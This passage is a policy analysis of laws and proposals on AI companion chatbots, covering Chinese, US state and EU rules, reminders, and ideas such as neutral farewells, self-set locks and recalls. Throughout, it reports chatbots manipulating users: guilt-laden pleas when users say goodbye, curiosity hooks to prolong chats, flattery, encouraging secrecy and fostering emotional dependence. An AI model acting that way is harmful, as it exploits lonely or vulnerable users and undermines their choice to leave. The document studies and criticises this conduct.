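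The campus experiment supports an argument for an age limit even if social media isn't addictive. If every 14-year-old has to leave, none of them misses out by leaving. But this argument applies only if most of them do leave. While four in five are still on social media, a child who obeys the law is like the student who gives up TikTok alone, which was the worst of the experiment's three outcomes.

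## What companion-chatbot laws require

Australia's age limit forces children to leave. Most companion-chatbot laws instead let users stay and regulate what companies may do, usually with much stricter rules for children than for adults. The rules for adults are a better guide to whether lawmakers accept the exit argument, because the argument's first premise doesn't cover children.

### China's rules for users of any age

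China has gone furthest in protecting adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The measures cover services that imitate a human personality to provide sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer-service bots, work assistants and teaching tools that don't provide such interaction.

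Article 19 requires companies to offer a convenient way to log out. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly, and the company may not hold the user back by continuing the conversation. This duty to let users leave is the third step on the scale of possible rules, but it covers ending a single conversation as well as ending a subscription.

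The rule applies whatever the chatbot writes. A guilt-laden plea would break it, as would the "one more thing" message that kept people longest in the farewell experiment. Strictly, an honest reminder about a cover letter due at midnight would also break it, although the user could still send another message if she changed her mind. It is unclear whether "I'm off to bed" counts as asking to leave or the user has to type a particular word.

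Article 8 reaches the fifth step, design limits. Companies may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Both bans protect adults as well as children. The first could be hard to enforce, because an official would apparently have to show excessive pandering, dependence and damaged relationships, and lonely people often had few relationships before they started using the chatbot. Article 10 also forbids companies to make dependence, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of the service. A violation of this rule is easier to prove if the company put the goal in writing.

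When someone uses a companion chatbot for more than two hours without a break, the company must remind them to watch the time, and must repeat the reminder every two hours after that. If the company notices signs of excessive dependence, it must also display a prominent notice that the replies come from AI.

The measures are stricter for minors. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion. A special mode for minors must include optional time limits and let parents block characters and restrict spending.

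Some of these protections reduce users' privacy. Companies must collect users' ages and details such as an emergency contact, watch for extreme distress, and alert that contact if a user's life seems to be in danger. Article 8 also bans content that offends "core socialist values". Another country could copy Article 19 without these other rules, because a company doesn't need to know who users are to let them leave.

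The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000, which is less than a fifth of a cent per user for an app with 20 million users.

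The greater threat to a company is that regulators can stop it from registering new users or order it to close the service. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment, and must remove apps that break the rules. Belgium's loot-box ban had no comparable check, which is partly why so many games didn't comply.

### What Chinese users lost

Several large companies withdrew companion features just before the measures took effect. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reports that ByteDance's assistant Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had let users create agents with a fixed persona and tone, such as a tutor or a companion. ByteDance gave 12 days' notice that Doubao's agents would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba gave users of Qwen's humanlike agents six days. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Tencent had removed a similar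 feature from its assistant Yuanbao in June.

Doubao attributed the withdrawal to "product function adjustments" and didn't mention the law. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that one Chinese technology commentator thought the features might also have been making too little money. But three rivals withdrew similar features within about six weeks, so the new rules were probably a major reason.

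*ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, so ByteDance still offers companions. A company with a general assistant may find it simpler to move companions elsewhere than to apply rules about emotional dependence to a product that people also use for spreadsheets. Separating these two uses, which ChatGPT combines, also makes the law easier to apply.

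But users who were happy with their companions had to give them up. Some protested on the social network Weibo that they had relied on them for a long time. Doubao let people view and export their conversations until 15 October, while Qwen's users lost access to their settings and past chats. So a law that requires companies to make leaving easy seems to have led them to cut off users who wanted to stay. Article 20 requires companies to give notice before they close a service but doesn't specify how much, and six days is very little notice for someone who has talked to a persona for a year.

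### The first American laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Companies must tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. They must also have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The law doesn't limit how a chatbot builds attachment or responds to a goodbye, so for adults it reaches only the second step of the scale.

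California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this, suggest a break every three hours and block sexually explicit material. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) that SB 243 lacks the bans on manipulative engagement techniques in Washington's and Oregon's laws.

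California's original bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, whether the user was an adult or a child. According to a California Legislature analysis, tactics for drawing lonely people back in could amount to emotional manipulation. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, choosing disclosure instead of a design limit for adults.

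By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), written by three lawyers, compares them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, such as parental controls and measures against emotional dependence. Several forbid chatbots from posing as licensed therapists. The common requirements don't include a duty to let users leave.

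The states also define the product differently. Most cover chatbots that show human-like features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover anything that simulates human conversation, including general assistants such as ChatGPT, with exemptions for uses such as customer service.

### Washington's ban on guilt-laden goodbyes

Washington's House Bill 2225 deals more directly with users leaving a chatbot than New York's 2025 law or SB 243 does. The governor signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Users must be told at the start, and then every three hours, or every hour for minors, that the chatbot isn't human.

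The rules about leaving a chatbot protect only minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a company that knows a user is a minor, or that aims its chatbot at minors, to take reasonable measures against eight "manipulative engagement techniques". One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment because the user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account. Others include prompting users to return for companionship, excessive praise, simulated romance, and asking for money as though the relationship depended on it.

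The plea "I exist solely for you", a kind that users already resent, would clearly violate the law if a chatbot sent it to a 15-year-old who had said goodbye. The curiosity hook, the tactic that kept people chatting longest, is a harder case because it doesn't simulate a painful feeling. A lawyer challenging it would have to argue that it falls under a separate ban on statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", or that the list of eight techniques isn't complete.

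The rule on simulated distress has an advantage over several of the others because it doesn't mention design, whereas the bans on excessive praise and on discouraging breaks cover what someone "designed" for that purpose. The distress rule should apply even if the model learned its pleas from romantic fiction and nobody at the company wrote them. But the company only has to take reasonable measures, so one stray message wouldn't necessarily break the law.

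Testimony reproduced in The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked legislators to extend the ban on manipulative techniques to all users because "Many adults are vulnerable too!" Legislators kept the ban limited to minors, so the law lets chatbots beg users to stay once they turn 18.

Washington's one small design limit for adults requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human or contradicting the disclosure. This would help someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who believed that a Meta chatbot was a real woman. It probably doesn't forbid "I'll miss you", since a chatbot can produce that sentence without claiming to be human.

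Oregon passed a similar law a week later. It requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls the two laws a new generation because they also cover chatbot design and how companies pursue engagement.

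### Children's laws that also affect adults

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Hochul signed a bill that bans twelve "unsafe" features for minors from January. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or has human emotions. It also may not imply a personal relationship, flatter the user, encourage secrecy or make emotional appeals, which would include most pleas to stay.

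New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 1,000 affected children as one violation, the maximum would be $25 million, several hundred times the largest Chinese fine. The law also voids any contract that waives it, so companies can't use their terms of service to escape liability, the kind of defence OpenAI raised in the Raine case.

These bans apply to nearly any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, including ChatGPT. They could easily prohibit harmless replies. A chatbot must not offer a "personal opinion" even when a child asks which of two novels is better, and "What a great question!" might count as flattery. It also must not use health or personal information from an earlier session, so a homework chatbot might have to ask a girl with dyslexia about her needs every evening.

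The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the law would in effect ban minors from useful tools. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Gluck's concern that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". But Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country.

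The law also affects adults, because a company must use an approved method to determine that a user isn't a minor before offering the twelve features. Clicking "I am over 18" isn't enough. Companies must offer more than one method, including at least one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. This partly answers ITIF's worry about people having to reveal their identities.

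An adult who wanted a less clingy companion might therefore get one by declining the age check. This would be an unusual design limit because it would apply until the user opts out. But a company doesn't have to serve people who decline the check, and a company that estimates ages from other information might classify her as an adult anyway.

California has taken a similar approach. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have forbidden companies to offer children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom feared that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Connecticut has since passed a law that uses the same test of what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of doing.

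On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must also undergo independent audits. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. A small company that can't afford good age checks might choose the second option, and its adult customers would then have time limits too.

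### Congress and the courts

Congress has left chatbot regulation mostly to the states, though it was considering several proposals in the autumn of 2026. One of them, the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws but said that a proposed federal law overriding them should exempt child-safety rules. A state that protects only children therefore takes less political risk.

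The First Amendment gives states another reason to avoid rules for adults. No court seems to have ruled yet on a First Amendment challenge to a companion-chatbot law, and most of the laws that limit design don't take effect until 2027. Courts could strike down even rules for children, as the Supreme Court did in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) with California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. New York's ban on personal opinions looks especially open to challenge because it restricts what a chatbot may say on almost any subject.

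Washington's rule forbids some messages and not others. A requirement to stop when the user says goodbye, such as the one in China's Article 19, should be easier to defend against a challenge because it would apply equally to every message the chatbot might send.

States can also use their existing general consumer laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. If they win on the deception claim, adults could gain some protection without a new statute, but only against deception.

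### European law on manipulation and dependence

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation of adults since February 2025. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four further conditions hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
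- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot that keeps someone up for an extra minute and a half doesn't cause significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so a year of lost sleep might count, but a regulator would still have to connect it to particular techniques. The requirement that techniques be "purposefully" manipulative could also be hard to meet if nobody wrote the chatbot's pleas for the user to stay. Article 5 therefore applies in extreme cases even when users are free to leave, but it doesn't cover most everyday pressure.

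Article 5 also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation" in ways likely to cause significant harm. The preamble's examples of such a situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. A recently widowed accountant might not qualify, although her bereavement may affect her judgement more than a low income would.

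On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed more specific rules for children in its KIDS Act. Companies whose chatbots minors can use would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends* that the rule covers companions and general chatbots, and that companies would have to assess the risk before launch. A chatbot inside a social network or game could not switch on automatically, and opting out would have to be easy. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

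Roeingh argues that nobody has drawn a clear line between attachment and dependence. A chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and invite them back without any single message being obviously wrong. A company would have to predict the effect of many such messages over months, and it might not know how the same design affects a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old.

The KIDS Act would also limit memory, much as New York does, by stopping chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. Kirk and colleagues' trial weakens the case for this limit, because memory made no detectable difference to how much the adult participants liked the model, though children might differ. A better argument is that a chatbot with no memory gives a child less shared history to lose, which makes leaving easier. But the limit could also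 make the chatbot less useful, and the safety exception has to work well, because a chatbot that keeps no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from one day to the next is dangerous.

Italy has used privacy law instead. Its data protection authority, which had already acted against Replika in 2023, fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million in April 2025. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had explained its practices poorly and had not checked users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. These faults have little to do with whether adults can leave, and Luka could correct them all while still having Replika plead with users to stay.

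### Which laws leave adults to protect themselves

The table shows the main duties under seven of these laws. The KIDS Act is only a proposal.

| Law | Disclosure | Duty to let users leave | Design limits for minors | Design limits for adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | AI notice, plus a time reminder every two hours of continuous use | Yes, including ending a conversation | No virtual partners or relatives | No inducing dependence by pandering, no harmful manipulation |
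| New York's 2025 law | At the start and every three hours | None | None | None on attachment |
| California's SB 243 | If people might be misled; every three hours for known minors | None | No sexually explicit material | None on attachment |
| Washington's HB 2225 | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | None as such | Eight manipulative techniques, including guilt at goodbye | No claiming to be human |
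| New York's S9051B | Leaves the 2025 law in place | None as such | Twelve banned features | The same twelve, until the company has checked the user's age |
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless it is obvious | None | Harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | The same as for minors |
| Proposed KIDS Act | Left to the AI Act | Easy opt-out from chatbots in other services | No features likely to create dependence, no memory by default | None directly |

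New York's 2025 law and SB 243 in effect apply the exit argument to adults. So does Washington's law, apart from its ban on chatbots claiming to be human. Under these laws, companies must tell adults what they are talking to and offer help in a crisis, but it is otherwise up to adults to stop when they want to. New York's new law works in much the same way once a company has checked an adult's age. China rejects the exit argument for everyone, at least on paper. Under the AI Act, the argument fails only when the harm is significant.

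Washington's legislators found that companion chatbots may influence the beliefs, feelings and behaviour of users in general, and that the risk is greater for minors. Someone who thinks adults have a right to run their own lives could accept both findings and still limit design only for children. That right is a reasonable basis for letting adults have romantic chatbots, but a poor reason to let chatbots simulate guilt when an adult says goodbye, because doing so interferes with the choice the law is supposed to respect.

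The exit argument's second premise requires effective exit, but New York's 2025 law, SB 243 and Washington's law don't require companies to let adults end a conversation without interference or to give them a usable export of their history. General cancellation law covers only paid subscriptions. China requires companies to do both, although it doesn't rely on the exit argument. In addition to Article 19, its measures let users copy and delete their chat records. A legislature that relies on adults to protect themselves by leaving has more reason than China to make sure they can leave.

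### Whether reminders work

In many American states, these laws mainly add a recurring reminder to adults' ordinary conversations with chatbots. Some reminders repeat that the chatbot isn't human, and others, like China's two-hour notice, show how long people have been using it.

Most adult users already know that the chatbot is a machine without a reminder. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to an AI and still became more attached to the warm versions. The disclosure is still worthwhile for people like Wongbandue, and it barely inconveniences everyone else. But repeating it after three hours is unlikely to change much for someone who knew all along.

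The public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the communication researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that such reminders could do harm. A lonely person may feel worse when told that her listener isn't real, and a user in crisis may take the reminder as a sign that nobody cares. The concern is plausible, but their argument draws mostly on related research rather than trials of the reminders themselves.

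A different weakness of time reminders is that few people will see them. Even by the higher estimate, the average Character.AI user spends 80 minutes a day on the service, less than the two hours of continuous use that trigger China's reminder. Attachment can also grow through much shorter conversations. Kirk and colleagues' participants never talked for more than ten minutes at a time, so no law would have required a reminder after the start of a session.

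Some reminders would also come too late for someone with a bedtime. A user who starts at ten and means to stop at eleven would get the Chinese reminder at midnight and a three-hourly one at one in the morning. Washington's hourly notice for minors would arrive at eleven, but it would remind the user that the chatbot isn't human, not that it's late.

Evidence from other products suggests that reminders have small effects. In 2014 Michael Auer and colleagues studied a gambling site that had introduced a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive spins on its online slots. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. Nine times as many players stopped at 1,000 spins after the change, but they were only about 1% of those who saw the pop-up.

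TikTok had a similar result with a prompt that appeared by default after teenagers had used the app for an hour. They could continue by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, the prompt reduced their average time on the app from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

An interruption can work better if it comes before someone starts and gives them an easy way to back out. In 2023 David Grüning and colleagues studied 280 people who had installed one sec, an app that makes users wait briefly when they open a distracting app and then asks whether they still want to. They backed out 36% of the time. In a separate experiment, the option to back out helped most, the delay helped somewhat, and a message asking people to reflect made no clear difference. The 280 people had chosen to install one sec, so the app would probably do less for people who hadn't asked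 for help. Of the three features, the message was the least useful and most resembles what these laws require.

No trial seems to have tested the required reminders on people using their own companion chatbots at home. Comparing states won't show whether the reminders work, because Washington's teenagers will start getting more frequent reminders than California's in January, when Washington's ban on manipulative techniques also takes effect. A chatbot company could run a much better test by randomly assigning users to see a reminder every hour, every three hours or never, then comparing when they log off and how they feel the next day.

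## Proposals that tie duties to ease of leaving

A reminder can prompt a user to think about leaving, but it doesn't make leaving easier. Several proposals aim to make it easier, or would require more of companies whose users find it hard to leave. They fall between leaving adults' use to the market and restricting the product for everyone. A model bill from the privacy group EPIC (2026) would restrict it for everyone. The bill covers all chatbots and users of all ages, and would limit companies' use of personal data so that chatbots have fewer companion-like features, even for users who are content with them.

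### The comparison with divorce

Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, argues that American states have long regulated close relationships, including how they end, although many people think of relationships as private and outside the law. A married person is free to divorce, but courts don't treat that freedom as enough protection. They divide property and award support partly because one spouse may have given up years of earnings to care for the family at home. Domestic violence law rests on a similar concern, since abusers often make leaving harder by isolating their partners.

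Huntington sees a comparable imbalance of power between users and technology companies, though she doesn't think chatbots are like spouses. In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, she says users may feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are in one with a company. She isn't hostile to the product, and felt better after complaining about work to her own companion for 35 minutes. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* draws on her work to suggest questions for regulators, including whether users can detach and whether the design makes exit possible.

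Huntington mentions several limits to the comparison. Family law doesn't regulate friendship, which may be closer to what companion chatbots offer. Only a minority of states explicitly regulate emotional abuse between adults, partly because it is hard to define and often consists of speech. She therefore thinks lighter measures, such as warning labels and crisis pop-ups, may be appropriate for adults, with stricter design rules for minors. Her argument offers more support for rules about how a relationship ends than for rules about how warm a chatbot may be.

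### Neutral farewells by default

Under the narrowest proposal, a chatbot would answer a clear goodbye with a short goodbye, without asking a question, raising a new topic or claiming distress, unless the user had chosen otherwise. Namvarpour and colleagues would add natural stopping points and a way to save the state of a conversation, so that a user could leave halfway through a story without losing anything.

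This rule helps make the second premise true, because a user who stays does so without pressure. Someone who has no trouble leaving would lose very little, perhaps an occasional useful reminder. The rule also takes little testing to check. If a chatbot pleaded after 2% of goodbyes, 200 test conversations would all be free of pleading only about 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018).

The main objection is that the rule takes effect too late and doesn't help users who never get as far as saying goodbye. A company could have its chatbot start a cliffhanger at 10:55, before the user mentions going to bed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists the lack of natural endpoints as a potentially harmful feature of these products, and a polite farewell doesn't create an endpoint.

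### Locks that users set in advance

Self-exclusion could work for chatbots much as it does for gambling. A user might block her companion chatbot after 11 p.m., or for six months. She could make the block stricter immediately but would have to wait, say, 48 hours to loosen it, as with a bank's block on gambling payments.

*The Agony of Opacity* (2025) makes a milder proposal for people who use AI for mental health support. They would choose in advance the nudges that might protect them from emotional dependence. The idea comes from advance directives, in which patients record, while they are well, what care they want in a crisis.

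A lock is consistent with the first premise and helps make the second true for people with poor self-control. Family law has a rough precedent. Huntington notes that in civil domestic violence cases, the victim decides whether to seek the state's protection and when to end it.

ITIF also prefers controls that families choose over limits that lawmakers impose, although its detailed proposals concern children. Ambrose wants phones and computers to offer a "child flag", which parents would set once per device to tell apps that the user is underage. She praises a Senate bill for letting parents set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications. Adults could have the same controls over their own use. ITIF's objection to a vague duty of loyalty is much weaker against a requirement to offer these controls, which a law can describe precisely.

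If companies have to offer the lock at sign-up instead of burying it in a settings menu, it costs contented users one extra screen.

A user who has locked themselves out of one chatbot can open another more easily than a self-excluded gambler can find an unlicensed casino. A register shared by every chatbot company would prevent some of this switching, but it would also create a list of people who feel dependent on chatbots. A lock on the user's own phone would avoid the list. General assistants are harder to lock, because a user may need ChatGPT for work. The lock would have to block companionship and allow everything else, and it isn't obvious whether helping with an email to an ex-husband counts as companionship.

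Losing access can also be frightening. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find a companion site unavailable. A lock she had set herself would probably be less of a shock, but the locked screen ought to show a crisis line.

### Taking the companion elsewhere

A portability rule would require companies to give users their chats, the stored memories and the written instructions that define a persona, in a format that rivals can read. The rule mainly targets the fourth premise, since a company has more reason to keep its product good if customers can take their history to a competitor. The only loss to contented users would be any development costs that companies pass on to them.

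Portability mostly helps people who want to switch to another chatbot, and even they must leave behind the model that gives their companion its voice. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of five Reddit groups about AI relationships, found that users who thought a change to their companion was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. An export that almost recreates a lost persona could encourage this. It may also tempt someone trying to give up chatbots altogether, since she can use the file to bring her companion back in five minutes.

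### Notice before a companion changes

Sometimes the company ends the relationship. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen posts and found that 50 discussed a serious disruption to someone's connection with an AI companion, whether the user or the company had caused it. They found no major platform that had deliberately designed an ending for these relationships.

A wind-down duty would require companies to give users a minimum notice period and a working export before closing a chatbot. The makers of Dot, a small companion app, came closer than most to doing this. According to Futurism's *Farewell, My Beloved*, they gave users a month to save their chat logs and say goodbye before the app went offline in October 2025. Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a consumer group's proposal to keep human-like chatbot features from minors, comes with a note to lawmakers. The note recommends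 letting companies slowly wind down use by existing users while admitting no new ones, because abrupt updates have triggered mental health crises.

Giving users notice supports the second premise by letting them leave on their own terms. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure, though they may have been less attached to begin with. Leaving by choice can still hurt. A married father who uninstalled an app in which a female knight protected him wrote, "Now I feel empty." One of the researchers' designs is meant to prevent such pain with a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan users know about from the start.

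Running an old model alongside a new one costs money, so satisfied users might pay more or wait longer for improvements. Safety is a more serious objection, because a company should immediately change a chatbot that has started encouraging self-harm. The duty therefore needs an exception for emergencies, which companies will be tempted to stretch to cover ordinary cost-cutting. A bankrupt company may also be unable to afford a long transition period.

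### Tests for dependence

Draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law (2026) published on 11 August describe how companies might look for problems before users report them. They interpret the state's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect in 2027. Among other things, Colorado Department of Law documents explain, the act requires safeguards against simulated emotional dependence for minors. In judging whether a company's measures were reasonable, the department would consider whether it:

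- regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, including whether the chatbot used loneliness, abandonment or guilt to prolong a chat;
- made sure that the safeguards still worked after model updates and new features;
- monitored the chatbot in use and acted on users' reports;
- promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

A tester might play a 15-year-old who is leaving for a party, and count how often the chatbot encourages her to stay in or keep their conversations secret. The method does not depend on the user's age, so a legislature could require the same tests for adults. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets a public hearing for 26 October. Tobey and colleagues think the final rules could influence other states, which have no comparable guidance.

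These tests examine what a chatbot writes, so they can't show whether users become dependent on it. Dependence is what matters for the third premise, that staying is evidence of benefit, and measuring it takes a trial with real people. Suppose 20% of users show some sign of dependence with the current version, and a warmer version adds one more such user in every 23, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, a company would need about 1,400 people on each version, probably for a month. OpenAI could do this easily, but a start-up might not manage it. Users with no difficulties would therefore get slower updates and perhaps have fewer companies to choose from.

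The main objection is that it is unclear what to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing measures of AI dependence didn't match participants' own reports of being dependent. How often people used a chatbot and how their behaviour changed over time seemed to be better signs than session length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emotional dependence as involving craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. Little of that would show up in a usage log, but failed attempts to leave may be easier to count.

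### Recalls

Bernstein would let a regulator take companion chatbots off the market. Before launching a chatbot, a company would have to show that the product has working guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. After launch, the company would have to report harms and changes in use, such as users spending more hours on it. Those reports could also include failed attempts to leave.

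A chatbot company could carry out a recall by remotely disabling a harmful feature while keeping the chatbot available, much as carmakers already fix some faults through remote software updates. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that manufacturers recall products because an agency could force them to.

She starts by rejecting the fourth premise, because she thinks competition rewards the most engaging chatbots. Most of her framework concerns children. For adults, she suggests the power could cover chatbots that operate without guardrails, encourage suicide or induce psychosis.

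A full recall could take away a companion that a user is happy with. Bernstein acknowledges that adults have reacted with great distress when companies altered their chatbots, and takes this as a reason to act before more people become attached. That distress is also a reason to remove one feature instead of the whole product whenever that would be enough.

Pre-market approval is harder to defend for adults. Researchers still disagree about whether companions displace friendships, so a company might be unable to prove that its product doesn't. Bernstein replies that approval decisions aren't final. More than a third of American drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. But a chatbot may change every month, and regulators would need to decide which updates require a new application. She also expects the framework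 to survive free-speech challenges, which seems too confident because the judge in the Garcia case left that question open.

### One test for three invented products

The test below is an illustration assembled from these proposals. No regulator uses it, and the products and numbers are invented. It has three questions:

1. Do users who wish to leave actually leave?
2. What does leaving cost them?
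3. Who fails to leave, and why?

An independent researcher asks 1,000 regular users of each product, in the morning, whether they want to stop using it for companionship, and asks them again a week later. Those who say yes both times have a considered wish to leave. After 90 days, the researcher checks how many of them have stopped.

| Product | Wished to leave | Left within 90 days | Main cost of leaving | Who stayed |
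|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with a neutral goodbye | 40 | 34 (85%) | A few minutes | People who also need it for work and drift into late-night chats |
| Paid companion that pleads | 200 | 70 (35%) | Guilt at every goodbye | Mostly isolated users |
| Grief companion with years of memories | 60 | 21 (35%) | Losing the memories | Bereaved users who dread a second loss |

Most of the assistant's users can leave when they want to, so lighter rules are enough for them. Six in 1,000 still failed to leave, which would be about seven million people at ChatGPT's scale. That is a good reason to require an optional lock on personal conversations, but not to make the assistant colder for everyone.

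The researcher needs to know how many users the paid companion's pleading keeps from leaving. Suppose the company turns the pleading off for a random half of users, and 55% of those who wish to leave do so, compared with 35% in the other half. The pleading would then be keeping one in five users who wish to leave, which supports requiring a neutral farewell and repeat tests after each update. If the company refuses, the regulator could order a recall that removes the pleading remotely. The 45% who stay even without the pleading need something else, such as a lock or help finding other company. Testers should also look beyond farewells, since one woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

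The grief companion has the same 35%, but it never pleads, so a rule about farewells would change nothing. A widow who has talked for six years to an imitation of her husband might want to stop, but closing the account would destroy the conversations. Her case supports an export option, long notice before any change, and a way to retire the companion while keeping a readable archive. It doesn't support limits on the companion's warmth, since leaving is hard partly because she values what she would lose.

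A company could cheat this test by making its users so attached that hardly any wish to leave. A man who has lost touch with his friends and is happy with his chatbot would never appear in the table. Under the first premise, his contentment is a reason not to intervene, but the product may have helped to isolate him. A regulator would therefore need to track users' friendships and well-being as well as their attempts to leave.
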